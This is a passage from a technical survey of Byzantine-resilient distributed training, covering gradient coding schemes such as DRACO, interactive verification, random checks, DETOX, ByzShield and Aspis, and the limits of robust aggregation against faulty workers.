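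For larger systems, the line becomes a polynomial curve of degree n − r. With 45 workers and s = 5, each share has r = 11 copies and the curve has degree 34. At least 40 of the 45 messages come from honest workers and lie on the correct curve. Any other curve of degree 34 meets the correct one at no more than 34 points, so even with the five false messages it can pass through only 39, and the correct curve is the only one that fits 40. The same argument holds for any n and s as long as r is at least 2s + 1, so this minimum number of copies is sufficient as well as necessary.

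The coordinator still has to find the curve. Testing every possible set of five faulty workers among 45 would require checking more than 1.2 million sets. Chen and colleagues describe a four-worker code in which the coordinator decodes all six pairs of messages and takes a vote, but they note that this does not scale.

### Finding the faulty workers from checks

It is faster to compute a few quantities that are zero whenever all the workers are honest. In the four-worker example, two such checks are m₁ − 2m₂ + m₃ and m₂ − 2m₃ + m₄, where m₁ to m₄ are the messages. Both are zero for evenly spaced points on a line. With the false message from worker 3, they are

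6 − 4 + 4 = 6 and 2 − 8 − 6 = −12.

An error e in worker 3's message changes the checks by e and −2e. The same error from worker 2 would change them by −2e and e, and an error from worker 1 or worker 4 would change only one of them. The values 6 and −12 therefore show that worker 3's message is too large by 6.

The honest part of the messages adds nothing to the checks, so the check values, which coding theorists call syndromes, depend only on the errors. *On formulas for decoding binary cyclic codes* describes the same principle for strings of bits, using certain entries of the string's Fourier transform as the checks.

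DRACO also uses Fourier checks. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of n numbers as a mixture of n waves with different frequencies. Chen and colleagues choose the workers' coefficients so that the honest messages, listed in the order of the workers, contain only n − 2s of these frequencies. The other 2s are absent unless somebody has lied. Decoding then has four steps:

1. The coordinator draws a random vector with one entry per parameter and takes its inner product with each message, meaning that it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Each worker's message is now a single number. An error in the message also changes this number, with probability 1.
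2. The coordinator measures the 2s frequencies that should be absent from the list of n numbers. These measurements are the checks.
3. From the checks, it works out which workers are faulty.
4. It discards those workers' messages and combines the rest into the full gradient, exactly as if the discarded workers had been late.

The random vector must stay secret until the messages have arrived. An attacker who knew the vector could choose an error whose inner product with it was zero, which no check would detect.

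Step 3 is the hardest. If one worker is faulty, each check equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, which is different for each worker. With four workers, the possible numbers are 1, −1, i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. An error of 6 from worker 3 gives the checks 6 and −6. Their ratio is −1, which is worker 3's number.

Several faulty workers produce a sum of such sequences. This sum follows a recurrence, in which each term is a fixed combination of the s terms before it, much as each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. The 2s checks provide s equations for the recurrence's s unknown coefficients. The coordinator solves these equations, extends the sequence to all n frequencies, and reverses the Fourier transform. This gives n numbers, and the nonzero ones mark the faulty workers.

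If the arithmetic is exact and at most s workers send errors, the 2s Fourier checks correctly identify those workers. If two different error patterns gave the same check values, their difference would be a non-zero pattern whose checks are all zero. But that difference would involve at most 2s workers, and any non-zero pattern on 2s or fewer workers makes at least one of the 2s checks non-zero.

Locating the faults takes little computation even for a large model, because after step 1 the coordinator handles only one number per worker. For s = 5, finding the recurrence requires solving five equations with five unknowns. Most of the work is in steps 1 and 4, which go through every entry of the messages and require computation proportional to the number of workers times the number of parameters. Krum compares the workers' messages in pairs, so its computation grows with the square of the number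 of workers.

The Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, so the messages could be twice as long as the gradient. Chen and colleagues avoid this by storing half of the gradient's entries in the real parts and the other half in the imaginary parts.

Computers round their results, however, so the decoder can flag the wrong worker as faulty. *On Securing Analog Lagrange Coded Computing from Colluding Adversaries* (2024), which analyses Fourier decoding in a related system, finds that when rounding errors are small, the typical mistake is to flag a neighbour of the faulty worker.

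### Convergence guarantees

Exact recovery makes every update the same as in a fault-free run, so the original method keeps its convergence guarantees. This holds for any loss function and any gradient-based update rule, including momentum and Adam.

Using the median changes the training method even when every worker is honest. If five honest workers send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 for one parameter, the average is 2, so lowering the parameter would reduce the loss, but the median is 0, so the parameter doesn't change. A convergence proof for the median must therefore make assumptions about how the honest gradients are distributed. Chen and colleagues add that such proofs often require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and that each training algorithm needs its own proof.

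*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between weak and strong Byzantine resilience. A proof of weak resilience guarantees only that training settles near a point where the gradient is zero, and attackers may be able to choose a point where the model performs badly, because small shifts in many entries add up. Moving each of a gradient's million entries by 0.001, for example, moves the whole vector by a distance of 1. Strong resilience also limits the attackers' influence on each entry. The paper counts DRACO as strongly resilient, along with Bulyan, a robust rule that repeatedly applies another rule such as Krum and then averages the values closest to the median in each entry. Bulyan needs at least 4s + 3 workers to tolerate s faulty ones. DRACO needs only 2s + 1, but with so few workers each one would have to compute the entire batch.

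### Experiments against the geometric median

Chen and colleagues compared DRACO with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. This is the ordinary median when there is a single parameter, but it has no simple formula for longer vectors, so a program has to approximate it iteratively.

The 2018 experiments used 45 workers on general-purpose machines in Amazon's cloud and models that are small by today's standards. The largest model in the full training runs was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters. The other three, two for recognizing handwritten digits and one for classifying film reviews, had between 154,000 and about a million parameters. In every step, one, three or five randomly chosen workers attacked by sending either their correct message multiplied by −100 or a vector with −100 in every entry.

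Ordinary averaging could fail with only one attacker, while DRACO converged in every experiment. Under the reversed-gradient attack, ResNet-18 reached 80% accuracy on a set of small photographs 2.6 to 4.1 times as fast with DRACO's repetition code as with the geometric median, and 2.0 to 3.3 times as fast with its cyclic code. DRACO also reached 90%, which the geometric median never did. On the film reviews, DRACO was 5.4 to 19 times as fast as the geometric median with the repetition code and 4.2 to 13 times as fast with the cyclic code. The repetition code was faster than the cyclic code in all these comparisons, even though the cyclic code uses a more elaborate decoder.

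Chen and colleagues also timed the parts of single training steps on ResNet-152, a much deeper image network, with five attackers and a batch of 180 examples. Each worker had four examples in plain training and 44 in DRACO, which used 11 copies of each share. Computing the gradients took about 1.6 seconds in plain training and 21 seconds in DRACO. Decoding took DRACO about 8 seconds, while the geometric median took 212 seconds under the constant attack and 161 seconds under the reversed-gradient attack.

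DRACO was therefore faster only because this median was so slow to compute. DRACO's computation and decoding took about 29 seconds, some 18 times as long as the computation in plain training. A robust rule that took a few seconds would have been faster than DRACO.

The attacks were also crude. A message 100 times as long as the others is easy to recognise, and a simple limit on length would probably have stopped both kinds of attack. DRACO's proof also covers subtler attacks, but the experiments do not show how well the geometric median would have worked against them, or how much accuracy a simple filter would have lost.

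### Comparison with cheaper robust rules

Damaskinos and colleagues compared DRACO with faster alternatives, using 19 workers, up to four of which could be faulty, and an image network with 1.75 million parameters. There were no attacks, so the comparison measured only the overhead of protection. Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages several of the messages with the lowest Krum scores, took 19% longer than plain training to reach half of the final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43% longer. DRACO achieved the same final accuracy as plain training, but its throughput, the number of gradients that reached the coordinator per second, was at least ten times lower than the other systems'.

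It is unclear how much of this gap is due to coding, because DRACO ran on PyTorch and the other systems ran on TensorFlow. Damaskinos and colleagues attribute DRACO's slowness mainly to the additional gradients, but they also found that reducing the fault budget from four to one, which cuts the copies from nine to three, hardly changed its throughput. They attribute this to decoding time, which depends on the number of workers and not on the fault budget. If so, computing the copies was not the main bottleneck in these runs.

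In the same tests, a median-based robust rule needed no more updates than plain training when each worker used 250 examples, but it never reached the same accuracy when each used 20. Damaskinos and colleagues point out that the median uses only one of the gradients it receives, so its result is noisier than an average, and small batches already make each gradient noisy. DRACO keeps the full average, but to tolerate up to four faulty workers it has to compute every gradient nine times.

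## Can fewer than 2s+1 copies be enough?

The minimum of 2s + 1 copies applies when the coordinator has only one message from each worker. Detecting an error takes only s + 1 copies. DRACO uses the other s copies only to determine which results are correct, so they are unnecessary in every step where no worker sends an incorrect result.

When workers disagree about a gradient, the coordinator can settle the dispute with less computation by computing that gradient itself or by giving the disputed share to more workers. Sending more queries to the same workers is not enough, because Byzantine workers can answer every query as if their false values were true.

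### A game with two liars

Hofmeister and colleagues explain local computation with a game. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers, each in its own envelope. Dan wants to know the sum. He can ask the players questions and open envelopes, but two of the three are liars and he doesn't know which.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 27. Alice is honest, Bob pretends that the seventh number is 9, and Carol pretends that the second is 7. Dan asks each player for the total and for the sum of the first four numbers, then subtracts to get the sum of the last four.

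| Player | Total | First four | Last four (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Bob | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Carol | 31 | 14 | 17 |

Alice and Bob disagree about the last four numbers. Dan asks both for the sum of the fifth and sixth, and both say 7, so they must disagree about the last two. He asks for the seventh number, and Alice says 6 while Bob says 9. He opens the seventh envelope, finds a 6 and eliminates Bob.

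Alice and Carol disagree about the first four numbers. Alice gives 5 for the sum of the first two and Carol gives 9. Both give 2 for the first, so they disagree about the second. Dan opens the second envelope, finds a 3 and eliminates Carol. Alice's total of 27 must be correct.

Dan has asked 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 questions. Asking every player for every number would have taken 24. He has opened two envelopes, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. If he had opened only the seventh, he would have had no way to choose between Alice and Carol.

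A dishonest worker gains nothing by changing its answers partway through. Two workers who disagree about a sum must disagree about at least one of its halves, so repeatedly halving the sum always leads to a single number that one of them got wrong.

### From envelopes to gradients

In training, the numbers are the gradients of single examples, and opening an envelope means that the coordinator computes one of them. The workers form teams of s + 1 that process the same examples, and each worker sends its usual sum. If the messages within every team agree, they are correct, because each team has at least one honest member, and the step is over. Otherwise the coordinator holds a match between two workers that disagree:

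1. It picks one parameter for which their messages differ. From here on, each answer is a single number instead of a vector with an entry for every parameter.
2. One worker sends its sum for half of the examples, and the other replies with one bit to accept or reject it. The coordinator moves to a half on which they disagree and repeats this step until one example is left.
3. The coordinator computes the gradient for that example and eliminates the worker that was wrong.

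Each match exposes at least one faulty worker, so s matches are always enough. Hofmeister and colleagues give an example with ten faulty workers, 10,000 examples and a million parameters stored in 16 bits each. Their scheme needs 11 full-length messages instead of DRACO's 21, cutting traffic to the coordinator by 48%. The coordinator computes at most ten gradients, while each worker computes 10,000.

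The answers in a match total fewer than 250 bits, but ten thousand examples require 14 halvings and up to 29 rounds of messages. Ten matches can therefore take 290 consecutive rounds. At 50 milliseconds per round, which is plausible over the internet, this would add about 15 seconds to the step. If the faulty workers stay the same and the coordinator bars exposed workers from later steps, the entire run needs at most ten matches.

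The coordinator also needs the data and enough hardware to run the model.

### Trading copies for local computation

With s + u copies, every team has at least u honest members. A value reported by fewer than u members must be false, so the coordinator can reject it without computing anything. To avoid this, Byzantine workers must report the same false value in groups of at least u. Each gradient the coordinator computes then exposes a whole group, so it never needs to compute more than ⌊s/u⌋ gradients.

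Hofmeister and colleagues proved that this is also the minimum when workers are arranged in such teams. The Byzantine workers can split into ⌊s/u⌋ groups of u, each altering a different gradient. For each altered gradient, u workers report one value and s workers report another, and either value could be wrong. If the coordinator leaves one of these gradients unchecked, two different totals remain possible.

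For s = 4, with 1,024 examples per team, the worst cases are as follows.

| Copies | Gradients the coordinator computes | Matches | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 84 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 63 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra copies are useful mainly because they reduce the number of rounds and protect against stragglers. They are a poor way to save computation, since the sixth copy requires 1,024 more gradients from the workers and saves the coordinator only two. If t workers may be late and s others may send false gradients, s + t + 1 copies are enough, provided the coordinator can compute up to s gradients itself. Tolerating five of each kind takes 11 copies, compared with 16 when the coordinator computes nothing.

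### Workers with different shares

Matches between two workers require both to have processed the same examples, which rules out a cyclic assignment. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) instead compares groups of workers, each just large enough to recover the full gradient. This method works for any assignment that gives every example the same number of copies.

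In the earlier example of the three-worker code, the partial gradients were 1, 2 and 3, and worker 1 acted as if g₂ were 3. The coordinator compares two groups of workers. Workers 1 and 3 give a full gradient of 7, and workers 2 and 3 give 6.

The coordinator asks all three workers to resend their combinations without g₃. They send 3.5, 2 and 0.5, and the two groups' values for g₁ + g₂ are 4 and 3. The coordinator then asks for the g₂ part alone, and the groups' values are 3 and 2. It computes g₂ itself, gets 2 and eliminates worker 1. Workers 2 and 3 give the correct total of 6, so two copies were enough to correct for one Byzantine worker.

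In general, the coordinator compares s + 1 groups, and Jain and colleagues proved that with fewer groups, liars could make all of them agree on a wrong answer. This flexibility requires more communication and computation. With 45 workers, s = 5 and six copies, 41 workers have to answer at each halving instead of two. The coordinator may also have to compute up to s + 1 − u gradients, which for s = 4 and six copies is three instead of two. Jain and colleagues leave open whether a better method could close this gap, and they do not consider rounding errors.

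Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, study a broader problem in which the coordinator needs the correct result of every sub-task, not only the sum. They found that staggered, cyclic assignments can reduce the number of local computations the liars can force. To force k local computations, the liars need k sub-tasks that the same uk workers all hold, and a cyclic assignment limits how often this happens. With ten liars, 11 copies and as many sub-tasks as workers, the coordinator computes at most six results itself, compared with ten under the general formula.

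The coordinator can sometimes identify a liar from which workers disagree, without computing anything itself. Suppose at most one worker lies, and worker 1 disagrees with worker 2 on one sub-task and with worker 3 on another. If worker 1 were honest, workers 2 and 3 would both be liars, so worker 1 must be the liar.

Rajesh and colleagues save communication by having one worker report each result while the others send one bit to accept or reject it. With six sub-tasks, six copies of each and four Byzantine workers, the coordinator receives at most eight full results instead of 36.

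These gains don't carry over well to gradients, because a cyclic assignment loses its advantage once there are many more sub-tasks than workers, and a batch usually has far more examples than there are workers. In the example with ten liars, five sub-tasks per worker are enough to bring the number of local computations back to ten. The coordinator could treat a whole share as one sub-task, but it would then have to compute a whole share's gradient each time.

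### Extra copies only after a mismatch

The coordinator can also leave all the computing to the workers. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) proposes a deterministic scheme in which s + 1 workers compute each gradient. If their answers differ, the coordinator assigns the disputed example to s more workers, takes a majority vote and excludes the workers that were wrong. Every dispute removes at least one faulty worker, so there can be at most s disputes. For s = 5, almost every step uses six copies instead of DRACO's eleven.

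A deterministic scheme needs at least s + 1 copies to guarantee a correct gradient in every step. Gupta and Vaidya use fewer by giving up that guarantee. In their randomised scheme, each gradient normally has one copy and the coordinator takes the plain average. After the messages arrive, the coordinator decides with probability q to check the step by having other workers repeat the computation, so a worker cannot know in advance which steps will go unchecked.

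With no mismatches, the average number of copies is 1 + sq. A worker that sends a false result whenever it can corrupts an average of (1 − q)/q updates before a check catches it. For s = 5, these formulas give the following figures.

| Steps checked | Average copies | False updates per faulty worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 99 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 19 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 |

Checking 5% of steps thus adds about 25% to the computation. Gupta and Vaidya report an expected efficiency of at least 95%, which suggests a smaller overhead, even though they assume that each checked step needs all 11 copies. They calculate the fraction of useful work in each step and average it over the steps, so a checked step counts the same as any other, although it takes as much work as 11 ordinary ones. On their worst-case assumption, total computation would rise by 50%.

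They also propose adjusting q during training so that more steps are checked when the loss is high. This may save little for language models, whose loss stays well above zero. At a loss of 3.8, with five faulty workers that each send false results in a tenth of steps, their formula calls for checking about 90% of steps.

### Harm before a faulty worker is caught

With a checking rate of 5%, a worker that returns false results in every step has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 90 steps. One that does so in a tenth of steps goes undetected ten times as long on average, but still corrupts about 19 updates before it is caught. Five such workers taking turns could corrupt about 95.

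The number of false updates is therefore limited, but a plain average puts no limit on their size. Gupta and Vaidya argue that the harm is temporary, since training converges from any starting point once the false updates stop. This is reassuring for a bowl-shaped loss, but for a neural network, one enormous update could destroy weeks of progress unless the coordinator can return to a saved copy of the model.

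Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, reject random checks for this reason, saying that some attacks do their damage within a few steps. In their setting, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker, so false values spread directly. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters while a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. Without a defence, several attacks left the final loss between 7.7 and 11.8, compared with 3.8 in normal training. These losses were measured at the end of full runs in which nobody removed the attackers, so they show how much damage the attacks can do but not how quickly.

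Their alternative compares each worker's output with a running average and repeats no work. It caught many attacks in six or seven steps but never caught workers that flipped the signs of gradients. Those sign flips raised the loss to between 3.9 and 4.0.

Random checks work better when something else limits the harm in each step. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combine them with clipping, a form of robust aggregation that caps how far any one gradient can pull the result. Their system has no trusted coordinator:

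1. Each worker publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its gradient that it cannot later change.
2. The workers jointly draw lots to choose validators and the workers they will check. A validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing its own.
3. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others recompute the gradient. They ban the accused worker if the report is true and the validator if it is false.

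In tests with an image network, seven of 16 workers were malicious, and the system usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the attack starting. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough to recover from every attack but one, and two were enough for all. Two validators use an eighth of the computing power, whereas a code that corrected seven errors would need 15 copies. When Gorbunov and colleagues trained a language model, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than retraining from scratch would have allowed. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) uses similar checks by randomly chosen workers but keeps the plain average.

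The validator in *Covenant-72B* uses a looser check that does not repeat a worker's computation. Each round, it tests whether a few participants' updates lower the loss on a small sample of data. A participant gets a negative score if its update lowers the loss more on random data than on its assigned data. This can catch participants that copy others' work, but it cannot confirm that an update is exactly right.

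Random checks work best against workers that misbehave repeatedly. A hardware error that happens only once will escape a 5% check 19 times out of 20. If the check catches it, a permanent ban removes a machine that may never fail again.

Bans also depend on being able to identify participants. Where anyone can join, an attacker can return under a new name or use many names at once. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making newcomers compute correct gradients for many steps before their gradients count, so that an attacker's computing power limits its influence.

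## What happens when there are more faulty workers than the code can correct?

A code that corrects errors exactly can fail completely if more workers are faulty than it is designed to handle. In DRACO's repetition code with three copies, for example, two colluding workers in the same group can outvote the third and set the full gradient to any value they like.

Correcting more faulty workers takes many more copies of each computation, so hybrid schemes use few copies and accept that faulty workers will win the vote in some groups. They then combine the groups' results with a robust rule, such as a median, instead of summing them.

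### Voting first, then a robust rule

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, proposed a scheme with four steps:

1. Before training, the coordinator divides the workers at random into groups of r, where r is odd. The groups stay the same for the whole run.
2. In each training step, all members of a group compute the gradient of the same examples. The coordinator takes the majority answer as the group's vote, or a vector of zeros if there is no majority.
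3. The coordinator sorts the votes at random into a few bundles and averages each bundle.
4. It applies a robust rule to these averages and updates the model with the result.

Averaging in step 3 cancels some of the noise in the votes and leaves the robust rule with fewer vectors to compare. But one false vote corrupts its bundle's average, so the method depends on the first two steps removing nearly all the false gradients.

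When workers are grouped at random, faulty workers are likely to control the vote in some groups. They control a group's vote if they hold at least (r + 1)/2 of its r places. If a fraction ε of all workers is faulty, the probability of this in any one group is roughly proportional to ε^((r+1)/2). There are n/r groups, so with q = εn faulty workers, the expected number of false votes is roughly proportional to ε^((r−1)/2) × q/r. Adding two copies therefore multiplies the expected number by about ε, apart from a constant factor.

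For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are faulty and the groups have five members. The expected number of false votes is about 0.013 out of 200, so nearly 99 random groupings in 100 contain none at all. Guaranteed correction of 20 errors would take 41 copies. (The formula that Rajput and colleagues prove for five or more copies is much looser. It requires ε to be below 1/40, and in this example it allows for almost five false votes.)

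The number of copies needed also grows slowly with the number of faulty workers, q. If at most one worker in 80 is faulty, 3 + 2 log₂ q copies are enough to keep the expected number of false votes at or below one. For 16 faulty workers, that is 11 copies, compared with 33 for exact correction.

Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX with 45 workers, five of them malicious, and three copies of each computation. The malicious workers used an attack called "a little is enough", in which they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients for each parameter, then all send the same value, close enough to the mean to look like ordinary noise. An image network trained with the coordinate-wise median alone reached 43.7% accuracy on photographs in ten classes, compared with 86.2% with DETOX. On a harder task with 100 classes, DETOX raised accuracy from 8.6% to 59.5%.

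Luck may explain part of this success. If five attackers are placed at random among 15 groups of three, there is about a 60% chance that no two of them share a group. In that case, the votes remove the attack entirely and the robust rule isn't needed.

DETOX also made training steps up to three times as fast, even though each worker computed three times as many gradients, because the coordinator had much less to do. Newer robust rules weaken this argument for redundant computation. The 2025 paper *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* presents a rule that strongly limits the attackers' influence and whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data.

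### When colluders choose their places

The DETOX calculations assume that faulty workers are scattered at random. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an adversary who knows the groups and chooses which workers to control.

With 15 workers in groups of three, an adversary that can choose which workers to corrupt needs only two in the same group to control one of the five votes, or 20% of the information the coordinator receives. Without redundancy, the same two workers would control two of 15 gradients, or 13.3%, so redundancy makes the attack stronger. Six colluders can control three of the five votes, which is enough to defeat a median. Without redundancy, they would control 40% of the gradients, and honest workers would still be in the majority.

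When too many workers are faulty, training with coded redundancy can fail even where robust aggregation without it succeeds. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, simulated linear regression with 15 workers, six of which reversed their gradients. DETOX, which uses redundant copies, diverged in all 100 runs, while the geometric median without copies converged slowly.

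How much this matters depends on what the attacker can do. DETOX keeps its groups for the whole run, so an attacker has plenty of time to learn them and take over the right machines. If the coordinator drew new groups in every step, an attacker with two fixed machines would have both in the same group in only one step out of seven. The worst case would then require an attacker who can take over different machines from one step to the next.

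### Spreading the copies

ByzShield keeps three copies but gives no two workers the same set of shares. With 15 workers, it splits the batch into 25 shares and arranges them in a five-by-five grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. Each worker gets five shares:

- For the first five workers, the coordinator adds each share's row and column numbers and divides by 5. One worker takes the shares with remainder 0, the next those with remainder 1, and so on.
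- For the next five workers, it doubles the row number before adding.
- For the last five, it triples the row number.

Each worker's shares lie on a line that wraps round at the edges of the grid. The five workers in a set have parallel lines, which never meet, while lines from different sets have different slopes and cross exactly once. Two workers therefore have at most one share in common, so two colluders can win the vote on at most one of the 25 shares, or 4%.

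The coordinator takes the majority answer for each share and then the coordinate-wise median of the 25 results. Each worker processes a fifth of the batch, as in DETOX, but has to send five gradients instead of one, because the coordinator takes a separate majority vote for each share.

The protection weakens as the number of colluders grows. Six well-chosen workers can win 12 of the 25 votes (48%), which is again worse than having no copies.

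### Checking who agrees with whom

Aspis, the main scheme of Konstantinidis and colleagues, spreads the work further and also looks for faulty workers. It creates one share for every trio of workers. With 15 workers there are 455 trios, and each worker belongs to 91 of them. Any two workers have 13 shares in common, one for each worker who could complete the trio.

The coordinator links two workers if their answers match on all 13. Honest workers always match one another, so if q workers are faulty, the honest ones form a clique of at least 15 − q workers, meaning a set in which every two workers are linked. If the largest clique is unique, the coordinator trusts only its members.

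Suppose two faulty workers falsify every share they hold. Each then disagrees with all 13 honest workers. An honest worker never disagrees with more than q = 2 others, so the coordinator identifies both faulty workers. To avoid detection, a faulty worker can disagree with at most two others.

The two faulty workers' best strategy is to pick two honest workers and contradict only them. The faulty workers then form a clique of 13 with the other 11 honest workers. The honest workers also form a clique of 13, and the coordinator cannot tell which clique is the honest one, so it falls back on majority votes followed by a median. But the faulty workers win the vote on only two of the 455 shares (about 0.4%), those assigned to both of them and one of the workers they contradict.

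Konstantinidis and colleagues proved that q faulty workers can corrupt at most C(2q, r)/2 shares when each share is copied to r workers, where C(2q, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers from 2q. The table gives the fraction of gradients corrupted by the most damaging attack on each scheme, with 15 workers and, for schemes that use copies, three copies.

| Scheme | Attack assumed | 2 colluders | 4 colluders | 6 colluders |
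|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | Each colluder falsifies its own gradient | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| DETOX | Colluders occupy groups in pairs | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| ByzShield | Worst set of workers, found by trying every set | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.480 |
| Aspis | All colluders contradict the same q honest workers | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.242 |

These figures are for an adversary who chooses which workers to corrupt. If five colluders happen to be in five different groups, DETOX loses no votes.

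Finding the largest clique is a hard problem in general, but it took at most 15 milliseconds for 100 workers in tests by Konstantinidis and colleagues. The main burden is communication, because each Aspis worker sends 91 separate gradients per step. Training took up to five times as long as with other methods. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, 91 gradients come to about 13 terabytes per worker per step. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis mainly for fairly compact models.

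The number of shares also requires a large batch. With 50 workers there would be 19,600 trios, and each needs at least one example.

Differences in batch size also make the experiments hard to interpret. When two or four of the 15 workers used the "a little is enough" attack, Aspis improved an image classifier's accuracy by at least 35% on average over DETOX and the plain median. But Aspis used batches of 14,560 examples, while the other methods used 480. All the methods went through the data 16 times, so Aspis made about 55 updates and the others about 1,700. The larger batches averaged out far more noise in each update, and the attackers had far fewer updates to corrupt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lower fraction of corrupted gradients.

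Most methods reached about 80% accuracy against simple gradient reversal. Aspis did less well, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute to its large batches. Their second scheme, Aspis+, needs only 35 shares for 15 workers. It reshuffles the assignment in every step and records disagreements over several steps. In tests with randomly chosen attackers who stayed the same for 50 steps, it identified all of them within about five steps. A machine with a lasting hardware fault behaves much like these attackers, so Aspis+ may be more useful than Aspis inside a data centre.

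### Why robust aggregation leaves an error

When some votes may be false, all these schemes end with a robust aggregation rule, so they inherit its weaknesses. The honest inputs to the rule differ because they come from different examples. If the coordinator assigns examples at random, these differences are noise that larger batches reduce, but if each worker has its own kind of data, they persist even with large batches.

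Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, and their data favour the values 0, 4, 4, 4 and 8. One worker misreports its data. If it is the first, the honest workers' data favour 5 on average. If it is the last, they favour 3. The coordinator receives the same messages in both cases. If it chooses 4, it is wrong by 1 either way, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error, however long the training lasts.

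*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a general version of this argument by constructing two problems that have different solutions but for which a robust rule returns the same result. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) describes how small deviations in every training step add up to a steady drift, so the model ends up solving a slightly different problem.

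The size of the unavoidable error depends on two numbers. G measures how much the honest workers' gradients still differ when the full gradient is zero, and B measures how fast the differences grow as the full gradient gets longer. According to a 2023 result that *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites, no distributed algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

G² × q/(n − (2 + B²)q).

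With 100 workers, 20 of them faulty, the fraction is 1/3 if B = 0 and 1/2 if B = 1. If B² = 3, the denominator is zero and no guarantee is possible, even though 80% of the workers are honest. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that when workers have different data, robust training can break down well before half of them are faulty.

The bound does not apply if honest workers also have copies of the faulty workers' data. A total of 2s + 1 copies removes the error, and fewer copies can reduce it.

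### Making honest messages more alike

Researchers often describe a robust rule by a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest messages is at most κ times the variance of those messages. A designer can therefore lower this bound by choosing a rule with a smaller κ or by making the honest messages more similar.

Overlapping data makes the honest workers' messages more alike. In the five-worker example, if each worker averages its own share with the next worker's, the honest messages favour 2, 4, 4, 6 and 4, so they range from 2 to 6 instead of from 0 to 8. A false message must then be closer to the honest ones to go unnoticed. An honest worker also holds a copy of the lying worker's share, so those examples still count.

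In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) describe a training method that combines coded redundancy with robust aggregation. Shares of the training data are assigned so that any two workers have the same number in common. Each worker divides the partial gradient for each of its shares by the number of copies of that share, then sends the sum as a single vector. The coordinator applies a robust rule to these vectors without trying to decode them.

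In one experiment, 100 workers trained a linear regression model on 1,000 examples, with four copies of each. When ten workers flipped the signs of their messages, the model learned almost as fast as without an attack. The coded scheme in which the coordinator computes some gradients itself would need 11 copies to guarantee that. However, all the examples came from the same distribution, which is the easiest case for a robust rule.

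In a second, harder experiment, the workers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Each share of the data contained only one kind of digit, and a fifth of the workers were malicious. The median did even worse than plain averaging when the shares were not copied, but it gave the best results of all the methods tested when there were ten copies of each share. Exact correction would have needed 41 copies of each.

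The method's convergence proof does not cover these experiments, because it requires the robust rule to be accurate enough for the amount of overlap. Of the rules that Li, Xiao and Skoglund list, the trimmed mean has the best constant for accuracy. It discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Even with this rule, if a fifth of the workers are faulty, the proof's condition holds only when every worker has more than 62.5% of the data. For 100 workers, that means at least 63 copies of each share, although 41 would be enough to recover the gradient exactly.

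*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) uses a cyclic assignment instead. Each of the n workers stores the whole dataset, divided into n shares. In each step, the coordinator shuffles the shares and assigns each worker d consecutive ones, and the worker sends back the average of their gradients. The variance of the honest messages falls to (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) of its original value. With 100 workers, this is about 9% for d = 10, 4% for d = 20, and zero for d = 100.

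The only experiments were on linear regression with 100 parameters. Twenty of the 100 workers multiplied their messages by −2. With 20 shares per worker, the method performed very close to DRACO, the exact code, which needed 41 shares per worker. Its advantage over robust rules without overlapping shares was larger when the shares differed more.

The method also works with compressed messages, which DRACO's decoder cannot handle. In a test with 30 attackers, each honest worker sent only 30 of its 100 gradient entries, chosen at random. With three shares per worker, the method beat the existing ones when the coordinator first replaced each message with an average of its nearest neighbours. Without that step, an existing method that discards unusually long messages did slightly better.

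Most of the gain in these experiments may come from averaging rather than overlap. If each worker processed d times as many fresh examples, with no copies, the variance of its message would fall to 1/d of its original value, or 10% for d = 10 and 5% for d = 20. The overlapping assignment reduces it to 9% and 4%. As with stragglers, fresh examples are therefore better than copies when data are plentiful. Overlap is more useful when the dataset is small or when each worker has to keep the same data throughout, provided the data may be copied.

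### Robust rules on language models

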